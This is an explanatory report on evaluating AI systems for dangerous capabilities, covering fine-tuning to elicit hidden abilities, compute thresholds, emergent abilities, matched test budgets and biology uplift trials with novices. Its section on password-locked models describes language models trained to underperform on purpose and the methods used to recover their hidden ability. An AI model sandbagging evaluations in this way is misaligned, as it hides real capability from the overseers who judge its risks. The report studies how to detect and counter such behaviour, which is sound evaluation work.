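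O'Brien and colleagues doubt that they fine-tuned the model enough to settle the matter. Their training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $140 at an assumed price of $4 per processor-hour. The funded team in the earlier example had $200,000 for fine-tuning, enough for more than 1,000 such runs on a model of this size. Specialist data may limit attackers more than computing power does, because creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Evaluators should therefore specify how much good data the attacker could obtain as well as how much computing power they could buy.

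The resistance also depended on keeping the information out of the prompt. Filtered models performed well when given a passage containing the answer, and no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and such a passage. A test that excludes search tools could miss this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues add that if the information is easy to find online, a person could also find it without the model.

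These results concern factual knowledge in small models that weren't trained as assistants. They don't show that filtering would be as effective against hacking skill, which a model may be able to build from ordinary programming knowledge.

### Testing the method on a known hidden ability

Evaluators usually can't tell how much ability their fine-tuning has missed. They can with a password-locked model, because the password reveals its full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained theirs to imitate a much weaker model when the password was missing, then tried to recover the hidden ability without it. A natural measure of success is

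recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 75% of the hidden ability.

A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that required long answers, such as programming, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because each long answer contains more information and is harder to memorise. In a small experiment, models that had learned to hide the ability from the start needed two to four times as much data as models that learned to do so later.

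The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model often left performance far below what the model achieved with the password, however many answers the researchers used. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions from an Anthropic evaluation of Claude 3 that used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise if a model's hidden ability was greater than that of the people writing the demonstrations.

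Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise good answers, but it was less reliable. It recovered most of the locked model's programming ability but did much worse in mathematics when the model started out imitating a very weak one. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce correct answers that the model never produces.

Training on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked the model's ability in others, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked was much less effective. Evaluators who fine-tune only on harmless tasks, where a model is unlikely to underperform, may therefore miss abilities that it doesn't show on dangerous ones.

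O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), that found fine-tuning on a few examples especially efficient at bringing out hidden abilities. It is less certain that this also holds for abilities nobody hid on purpose. Further training also worked in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), but its authors suspect that password-locked models are easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals of their own. They had only ten test models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate how often the method would work.

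Researchers have since built more varied and more difficult test cases. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 locked models with four kinds of lock, ranging from a simple instruction to answer badly up to a password combined with circuit breaking. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains that if a model is trivial to unlock, success does not show that the method is good. A good method can also fail because the locking process destroyed the ability. Evaluators can rule this out by checking that the model still performs well when given the password.

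They also have to keep the password out of the elicitation method. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) correctly measures recovery on separate test questions. But for its password-locked models, the method uses recordings of the model's internal activity made with the password present, which evaluators of a real model would not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids this by writing the beginning of the model's answer, which partly restores the hidden ability without the password.

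### A procedure for choosing the dose

Evaluators should first run their fine-tuning method on several locked models, including some with strong locks. If the method recovers only half of a known ability, a low score on the model being tested is weak evidence of safety. Evaluators can't correct for this by doubling that model's score, because its hidden ability, if it has any, may be easier or harder to recover than the locked models' abilities.

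The next step is to remove the model's refusals and use the resulting score as the baseline. Evaluators should then increase the amount of fine-tuning in large steps, perhaps tenfold, up to the most data and computing power the attacker could obtain. For an attacker who can only use an interface, a small set of good demonstrations is enough.

Two controls help show whether fine-tuning drew out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. The first is the same model fine-tuned on an equal amount of unrelated text. The second is a model that lacks the skill, fine-tuned on the same specialist data. Ideally, this second model would differ from the tested model only in what it had learned, as in *Deep Ignorance*, but few developers will train another large model for this purpose. An older model with similar general ability is a cheaper but less exact substitute.

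In this invented example, the trigger score is 50%.

| Training tokens | Tested model, specialist data | Tested model, unrelated text | Control model, specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 22% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 38% | 21% |
| 1 million | 47% | 39% | 23% |
| 10 million | 52% | 39% | 28% |
| 100 million | 63% | 39% | 40% |

The first 100,000 tokens of specialist data raise the tested model's score by 23 points but the control's by only 1. Unrelated text alone adds 16 points, so most of the early gain must come from skills the model already had. From 100,000 to 100 million tokens, the tested model gains 18 points and the control gains 19, which suggests the tested model is now mostly learning new skills from the data. This split between existing and new skills is approximate, since the tested model may learn faster than the control.

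If the attacker can only use the model through an interface, the relevant score is about 45% and the model doesn't cross the threshold. If the weights are public and the attacker can collect 10 million tokens of good data, the relevant score is 52% and the model crosses it. The second verdict holds even though some of the points came from teaching the model, because the attacker would have the taught model.

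Each amount of fine-tuning needs several training runs, since results vary between runs. O'Brien and colleagues averaged four runs, but an attacker would keep the best model, so evaluators should choose the best run too. They need to choose it using the tuning tasks and then report that run's score on the evaluation tasks, for the same reason as with prompts. Wallace and colleagues did something similar in cybersecurity, using one set of challenges to decide when to stop training and the professional set for the final score. They also blocked websites with published solutions.

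## Comparing models of different sizes on equal terms

Once evaluators have settled the tokens, prompts and fine-tuning for one model, they usually want to compare its score with another model's, and the two rarely had the same amount of training. A model's size can mean its number of parameters or its training compute, the number of calculations that went into training it. Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP). For most language models, a rule of thumb connects the two:

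training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 FLOP, and so does training a model with half the parameters on twice the tokens.

Regulators and developers use size to decide which models to test, and people use it to guess what an untested model can do. Differences in size can also distort comparisons meant to measure the effect of something else, such as training data. Suppose one developer filters dangerous biology out of its training data, and another doesn't but uses ten times as much training compute. If the unfiltered model scores higher on a biology test, either difference could explain the gap. *Deep Ignorance* avoided this problem by using a matched control model, which comparisons between companies' models rarely have.

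### Training compute as a reason to test

The EU uses two compute thresholds to decide which rules a developer must follow, though only the higher one is in the AI Act itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers of models above 10^23 FLOP must follow transparency and copyright rules. Above 10^25 FLOP, they must also ensure their models are safe and secure. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are all above the higher threshold.

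Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and measuring it requires no elicitation. But exceeding 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risks, and the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice covers the most advanced models, and the experts who led its drafting assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with it, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They suggested updating the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, and exploring criteria based on capability, among other changes.

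The Code also requires lighter tests throughout a model's life and lets each developer choose what triggers them, such as training compute, elapsed time, wider user access or inference compute (the computing power a model uses when it runs). A developer that uses inference compute as a trigger could retest a model after letting it reason for ten times as long, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

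Anthropic's earlier policies used effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms and data:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a developer doubles its training compute and adopts methods that need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, as quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to monitor fine-tuning. From October 2024, Anthropic instead promised to check "routinely" whether effective compute had grown fourfold or six months had passed since the last full assessment, and to carry out a new one if either had happened. The post criticizes "routinely" as too vague, but an Anthropic employee replied that they read the new text as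 promising a full assessment at least every six months.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has been committed to publishing a Risk Report on its deployed models every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The reports also cover internal models if Anthropic finds that they could pose significant additional risks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, keeps these reports. A schedule based on dates can catch improvements that need no new training, such as better scaffolds, but a developer could also multiply its effective compute several times between two reports.

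### Why training compute predicts ability poorly

A model's training compute does not measure how well the developer used it. In an older example, Meta's LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, can outperform OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion, on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, attribute this to more training tokens and better data filtering. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate the training compute at about 8 × 10^22 FLOP for LLaMA-13B and 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3, so LLaMA-13B used about a quarter as much.

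Training compute can even fall from one leading model to the next. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how companies train their models, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have expected GPT-5 to be the weaker model.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, weakens the link further. Davidson and colleagues describe Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft researchers fine-tuned on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of subjects, although ChatGPT probably took about ten times as much compute to train. OpenAI hasn't published the figure, and the ratio could be anywhere from 4 to 24. The fine-tuning added only about 2.5% to Orca's own training compute, not counting the much larger amount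 used to train its teachers. Distillation needs a stronger teacher, so it can't improve the most advanced model, but it can bring models trained with less compute close to it.

Du and colleagues propose pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text, as a better predictor than compute. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how many tokens they had trained on. However, all the models had the same design and trained on the same mix of text. Loss figures from different companies aren't comparable, because a model that trains on easier text will have a lower loss without being more capable. Loss can therefore help a developer decide when to test its own next model, but it isn't a valid way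 for a regulator to rank several companies' models.

Training compute is therefore more useful for choosing which models to test closely than for deciding which are safe. Low training compute is weak evidence of safety, especially if the developer used a stronger model as a teacher.

### How a pass mark turns steady progress into a jump

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it from the small models' scores. If dangerous abilities are emergent, a safe result for one model is weak evidence that the next, larger model will be safe.

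Part of the effect is arithmetic. If a model must get all 20 steps of a task right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p^20.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 77% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |

Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 97% adds 18 points to the task score. If the trigger score is 50%, two models with almost the same skill at each step get opposite verdicts.

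Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring rules explain most reported jumps in ability. They had GPT-3 models of different sizes multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, scores on the longer answers jumped at the larger sizes. When the researchers instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92% of the jumps other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which give either full credit or none.

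Small tests can also make a model with partial skill look as if it has none. A model that gets 77% of steps right completes about one task in 190, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 tasks. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance.

A jump in score caused by the pass mark can still matter to an attacker. Someone who needs all 20 steps may gain nothing from a model that completes 19, so the score for the whole task is usually the right basis for a verdict. The score per step better predicts the verdict on the next model. Evaluators who recorded only that a model completed 12% of tasks might have thought the 50% trigger was far away, when a 7-point improvement per step was enough to reach it.

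The steps of a real task aren't independent, and a model can often try again. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right in a 20-step task, notices each failure and has enough tokens for one independent second attempt at each failed step. Its success rate per step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the task from 12% to 82%. A larger model that gets 97% of steps right but has no tokens left for second attempts has a 54% chance. A modest difference in the token budget can therefore outweigh a large difference in size.

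Later studies found jumps that remain under a different scoring rule. In experiments by Du and colleagues, scores on MMLU and three other tests of exam knowledge or mathematics stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and one of the others, the researchers still found the jump when they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which has no pass mark. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve without a minimum number of layers (the successive stages of processing in the network), however its answers are scored.

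Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that chance also affects whether a model of a given size learns a skill. They trained small models hundreds of times on addition, varying only the random seed, and tested them on numbers longer than those in the training data. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could do the longer sums and another that mostly couldn't, even under a continuous score. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. If researchers train only one model at each size, as they usually do, this gradual rise can look like a sudden jump.

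A similar split appeared on MMLU. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset part of it to random values and trained it again. They did this 80 times for each mix of training data. With one mix, some of the models scored near 0% because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% or more. Models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached about 25% or more with the same data.

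*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all. Most of the evidence comes from small or old models, so it doesn't establish how often the largest models of 2026 suddenly gain dangerous abilities. Evaluators should score individual steps as well as whole tasks, because this removes the jumps that come from the pass mark. They should also keep testing new models even when the step scores are low, because some jumps may be real.

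### Expressing better elicitation as training compute

An improvement of eight points may be large on one test and small on another. To compare such gains, Davidson and colleagues ask how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the training compute of a model whose score rises because of a technique such as a new prompt or tool. C′ is the training compute that a model of the same family would need to reach the higher score without the technique.

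In one of their examples, about 200 times as much training compute raised a mathematics score from 52% to 72%. A better way of training the program that checked the model's solutions added 8 points. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by the same factor, the gain is

200^(8/20) ≈ 8

The new training method was therefore worth about as much as eight times the compute on that test.

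Davidson and colleagues calculated such figures from published results and ran no experiments. Most of the techniques they studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% of the original training, but some techniques made the model far more expensive to run, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. With a gain of 5, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform some tasks like one trained with 10^25, even though its training compute was well below the EU's higher threshold. A gain above 5 is also larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute that triggered Anthropic's earlier tests.

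Repeated attempts can replace training compute too. AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, generates many solutions and selects a few to submit. A version with about 300 million parameters and 1 million solutions per problem outperformed one with 9 billion parameters and 1,000 solutions. The larger version took about 100 times as much compute to train. The smaller one made 1,000 times as many attempts at about a thirtieth of the compute each, so it used roughly 33 times as much inference compute. An evaluator who limited both versions to 1,000 solutions would have underestimated the smaller one.

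The measure assumes that the models being compared differ only in training compute and that their developers used that compute as efficiently as possible. Researchers often have to compare models that don't meet these conditions. Google's PaLM-540B, for instance, had too little training for its size. Davidson and colleagues used it as the larger model when they estimated the value of chain-of-thought prompting, so their estimate was too high.

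The calculation is also misleading when extra training barely helps. If ten times as much compute adds only 1 point, a technique that adds 8 points has a gain of 10^8, which mainly shows that training was a poor way to improve that score. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.2 million for one mathematics benchmark and considered some of their estimates implausibly high. For many tasks that require a model to run programs or browse the web, the measure is meaningless, because no amount of training lets a model do these things without a scaffold. Evaluators can compare two scaffolds instead.

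A technique's gain can also change with model size, and the gains from several techniques probably don't multiply. The figures come from 2023, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their techniques do well. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use the figures to correct a score, but can take them as a warning that comparing a carefully elicited small model with a poorly elicited large one may reveal little about the effect of size.

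### Tokens, money, computing power or time

A matched budget gives every model the same amount of a stated resource, and the choice of resource can change the result. In this invented example, a large model scores 60% and a small one scores 45% when each gets 10 million tokens per attempt. The small model gains 15 points each time its token budget grows tenfold. It costs a tenth as much per token, needs a fifth as much computing power per token, and works three times as fast. The table shows the results when the large model keeps its 10 million tokens and the small one gets an equal amount of each resource in turn.

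| Both models get the same | Small model's tokens | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 million | 45% | 60% |
| Time | 30 million | 52% | 60% |
| Inference compute | 50 million | 55% | 60% |
| Money | 100 million | 60% | 60% |

If the trigger score is 50%, the small model fails to cross it only when evaluators give both models the same number of tokens. The two models tie when evaluators spend the same amount of money on each.

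Giving each model the same number of tokens shows which one achieves more with the same amount of reading and writing. This basis is the easiest to apply, and it suits evaluators who want to follow progress over several years without adjusting for prices. However, companies divide text into tokens differently, so 10 million tokens may hold more text for one model than for another. Matching tokens also leaves out the main advantage of a small model, which is that an attacker can afford more of its tokens.

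If the attacker buys access from a provider, it is better to compare models at equal spending, because this shows which model gives the attacker the most help for a given sum. A threat model that sets a budget of $1,000 already implies this comparison. Prices also include profit margins and discounts, so a price cut can immediately change the result. The comparison should reflect that change, since the attacker benefits from the lower price too.

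Comparing models at equal inference compute makes sense when the threat is an attacker who has the weights and a fixed number of processors. Inference compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. Outsiders often can't calculate it for closed models, because the developers don't publish parameter counts. The developers can, and they need to if they are worried about the weights being stolen.

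Time matters most when the attacker has to finish before something happens, such as a software company fixing a flaw or a security team noticing an intruder. How much a model can do in a given time depends on the provider's hardware and how busy it is, so evaluators should measure the model's speed during the test. They should also decide whether the attacker could run many copies at once, which allows more attempts in the same time but doesn't shorten a single long attempt whose steps depend on one another.

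Two models that tie at one budget may not tie at another. Suppose the large model gains 20 points for each tenfold increase in spending and the small model gains 15. If they tie at one budget, the large model will lead by 5 points at ten times that budget.

| Cost per attempt | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 40% | 45% |
| $50 | 60% | 60% |
| $500 | 80% | 75% |

The small model is more useful to someone with $5 per attempt, and the large one to someone with $500. Evaluators who compare the models only at $50 will miss both differences. The figures also depend on the small model continuing to improve up to 1 billion tokens. If it stops improving at 50 million, it never scores above 55%, and the large model is already ahead at $50. Evaluators therefore need to test the small model at the larger budget before they conclude that the models are tied.

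Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on its score when tested with the attacker's resources, not on how another model performs. A matched comparison therefore affects the verdict only when a rule defines safety by reference to another model, as the EU's Code does.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

Under Appendix 2.2 of the Code, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one, which the Code calls the safe reference model. This status applies to one risk at a time, such as cyberattacks. A model with this status doesn't need evaluations by independent experts for that risk, and its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report. This saves effort when a developer releases a smaller or slightly altered version of a model it has already assessed.

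The new model must meet three conditions. The developer must be unable to foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities must all be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no reasonable grounds, including known differences between the models, to think the new one is materially riskier.

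The condition about scores is reliable only to the extent that both models are tested the same way. Appendix 2.2 doesn't explicitly require the two models to have the same token budget, number of attempts or scaffold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what eight developers report about elicitation, mentions flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results on long-form questions about weapons. Suppose the reference model has a 20% chance of answering each question correctly in one attempt, which gives it a pass@5 score of 67%. If the new model has a 50% chance on each question, it would score 50% with one attempt, lower than the reference model, but 97% with five independent attempts.

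Unequal tests can also make a new model look more dangerous than it is. If the reference model was tested two years ago with a crude scaffold, an equally capable new model tested with a good scaffold will score higher and lose the exemption. This error costs the developer money but leads to more testing, while the error in the pass@5 example leads to less testing.

Even a perfectly matched test can mislead if it uses only one budget. Suppose both models score 40% with 1 million tokens, but the reference model gains 5 points per tenfold increase and the new one gains 15. With 100 million tokens, they score 50% and 70%. Newer models often gain more from large budgets, but developers have an incentive to keep lightweight benchmarks cheap. Comparing models at equal token budgets can also mislead if their prices differ. If the new model performs as well per token as the reference model at a tenth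 of the price, an attacker with a fixed sum can get more out of it.

Other parts of the Code offer some protection against this mismatch. The benchmarks must follow the measure that governs model evaluations, and for full risk assessments Appendix 3 requires elicitation that matches what attackers could do. Most of the mismatch disappears if a developer tests both models to that standard at the same time. But the standard rises as techniques improve, and a model already on the market before the Commission published the Code can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment.

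The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error. With 400 tasks per benchmark and true success rates of 40%, the difference between two equally capable models has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 7 points, which is more than a negligible margin. On ten independent benchmarks, a new model that is exactly as capable as its reference has only about one chance in a thousand of scoring no higher on all of them. Developers therefore need some tolerance for chance differences, but the same tolerance can hide a small real increase in capability. Testing both models on the same tasks, several times each, reduces the noise, so developers need less tolerance.

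A long series of small increases could still add up to a large one. The Code limits this by requiring any newer reference model to have completed the full assessment, so a model that skipped parts of it as "similarly safe" apparently can't become the reference for the next. If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone finds a better way to elicit its capabilities, the developer has six months to find another or complete the missing parts of the new model's assessment. The new model could be in use throughout those six months with less testing than its risk requires.

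The most direct solution is to retest the reference model alongside the new one. The developer should be able to do this, since the Code allows a reference model only if the developer built it or has enough information about it. The developer can then apply equal elicitation effort to both models and compare them at two or more budgets, up to the most the attacker could afford. If the models' prices differ, the developer can match the budgets by money. At $5 per million tokens, one 10-million-token attempt at each of 100 tasks costs $5,000 per model.

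## Setting the amount of AI help in trials with people

Some thresholds, including the biology thresholds that refer to novices, concern what a person can do with a model's help, so the model's own score can't show whether they have been met. A model may answer every test question about a laboratory procedure correctly, yet a beginner who relies on it may ask the wrong question, miss an error in an answer or ruin the sample. Evaluators therefore also run uplift trials, which compare people who have AI help with people who do not.

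In an uplift trial, the dose is the AI help a person gets. It depends on the hours of access, the number and strength of the models, any training in using them, and whether the developer has switched off the safeguards that block dangerous requests. It also depends on the person's starting skill, which affects how much they can get out of an hour with a model. Participants choose how much of the offered help to use, so the actual dose can differ greatly from the one researchers assigned.

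Two trials from February 2026 gave novices similar models and reached very different results.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a real laboratory. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, chose their own materials and could repeat a task as often as time allowed.

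The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests). Before being assigned to a group, everyone took four hours of training in using language models. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

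Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average.

Because so few people finished the sequence, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The trial therefore suggests that AI helps modestly, but the pooled estimate is compatible with no help and with more than double the success rate.

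### Computer-based tasks with 57 novices

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, who had such a background and could program, worked on longer exercises, each under just one of those conditions. People with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

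The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. These figures appear to be odds ratios, with odds meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Both ratios are valid, but only the 3.4 can be compared with the 1.4 from the laboratory trial.

The 13-hour time limit applied to only one exercise, a long design problem in virology. AI brought no measurable benefit on that exercise, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. Most questions had a limit of 1.5 hours. On one virology test with that limit, the average score was 28% with AI and 5% without.

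Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests with expert results. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had at least three times as long, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the novices' lead came from AI.

### Why the results differ

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Physical laboratory work | Questions, design and programming |
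| Time allowed | 156 hours in total | 1.5 to 13 hours per task |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025 | Leading models of mid-2025 |
| Experience with AI | Four hours of training for all | Varied; some had tested models before |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off | Ordinary safeguards |
| Main outcome | Finishing all three core tasks | Accuracy on each task |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |

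Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the starting accuracy is 5%, the interval for the computer-based tasks corresponds to an accuracy 2.4 to 5.3 times as high. This slightly overlaps the laboratory interval, which ends at 2.62. If the true ratios were equal, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the two intervals.

The amount of AI help assigned doesn't explain the difference in any simple way either. The laboratory participants gained less even though they had many more hours and their models had fewer safeguards.

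The nature of the tasks is a more plausible explanation. Someone answering a question on a computer can simply copy the model's answer, but someone in the laboratory still has to carry out the procedure. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models scored 49% alone and novices with AI scored 25%. Much of the novices' gain could therefore have come from relaying some of the models' answers. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do manual tasks.

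The models also made mistakes that beginners couldn't catch. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first order sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to have ordered the right items.

The measured effect of AI help also depends on how success is scored. In the main laboratory result, a person who completed two of the three core tasks counted as a failure, whereas each answer on the computer-based tasks counted separately. The success rate without AI also limits how many times higher the rate with AI can be. Perfect help could multiply a 5% success rate by 20, but the 55% rate for growing cells by only 1.8. Some of the contrast between laboratory and computer-based tasks remains when the effects are expressed as odds ratios, which were about 1.8 for growing cells and 4.16 for the computer-based tasks.

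The laboratory study had low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The computer-based study gained precision from several hundred answers, but most came from the same ten people, so it is better evidence about a range of questions than about a range of novices.

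We can't tell from the two studies how much each of these differences contributed, because no group did laboratory work scored question by question or answered written questions under the laboratory trial's conditions. A single trial could separate planning from execution by having the same people write a procedure and then carry it out. If AI greatly improved the written procedures but not the laboratory results, the obstacle would be physical skill. If it improved neither, the participants probably weren't getting good information from the models.

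### Assigned and actual use

During the eight-week laboratory trial, each person in the AI group used between almost zero and 1.4 million tokens. Even the highest total was below the 2.5 million tokens that AISI's smaller budget allows a model for one attempt at a cyber task, although the two counts may not cover the same things. About 40% of the group never uploaded an image, so the models had no images of their cells or equipment.

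People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship, in which more AI help leads to more success, but the evidence is weak. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use, and the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so a large benefit is still possible. Heavy users may also differ from light users in other ways. For example, someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit.

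Comparing everyone who was offered AI with everyone who wasn't avoids that problem, because the groups were random. But the result is the average effect of an offer, including its effect on people who ignored it. If access helps only those who use it seriously, researchers can estimate the effect on them:

effect on users = difference between the groups / share of the AI group who used it

Suppose access raises success from 20% to 26%, and half of the group uses the models seriously. The gain among these users is 6/0.5, or 12 points. An attacker who has chosen to rely on AI is more like these users than like the average participant, so the larger figure may be more relevant. The estimate depends on how researchers define serious use, and they should define it before they see the results.

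In the computer-based study, participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, which gives a rough curve of capability over time for a person with a model. On most tests, people with AI kept improving their scores, while the scores of those without it barely changed. Participants could stop once they felt they were no longer making progress, so the later points on the curve may come from a different mix of people than the earlier ones.

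### Training, coaching and refusals

Two smaller or older studies show how easily researchers can change the amount of AI help without meaning to study its effect. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students wrote answers to questions about biological threats. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants were also trained to get good answers from the model.

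On a 10-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 added 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant. Only the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so their larger gain could have come from their skill, from the lack of refusals or from chance. To separate skill from refusals, the researchers would have needed to give both versions to both groups. With internet-only groups for comparison, that would have meant six groups of about 17 people each.

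The five-hour limit probably mattered less, since only two of the 100 participants ran out of time. Most stopped after three hours, so a longer limit wouldn't have led them to get more help from the model. The model also had no web browser or other tools, so a participant today would get much more help in the same number of hours.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. They had three days to carry out a common procedure with bacteria and could try it twice. Five had the internet, and the other five had the internet and OpenAI's o1.

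| | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Even if o1 made no difference, a first-attempt result at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time. The second attempt narrowed the gap from two people to one, so the apparent benefit of AI depends on how many attempts the threat model allows.

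When participants got stuck, an expert helped them, sometimes by suggesting how to write a prompt. The AI group therefore had some coaching as well as a model, and the control group had coaching that a lone attacker with only the internet wouldn't have. The coaching could have made the benefit of AI look larger or smaller. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the control group's success hard to interpret.

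Even the way people talk to a model can change how much it helps them. In early trials of the method, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and repeatedly got instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The researchers switched to typed conversations with o1, which seemed to solve the problem, though participants complained that its answers were too long.

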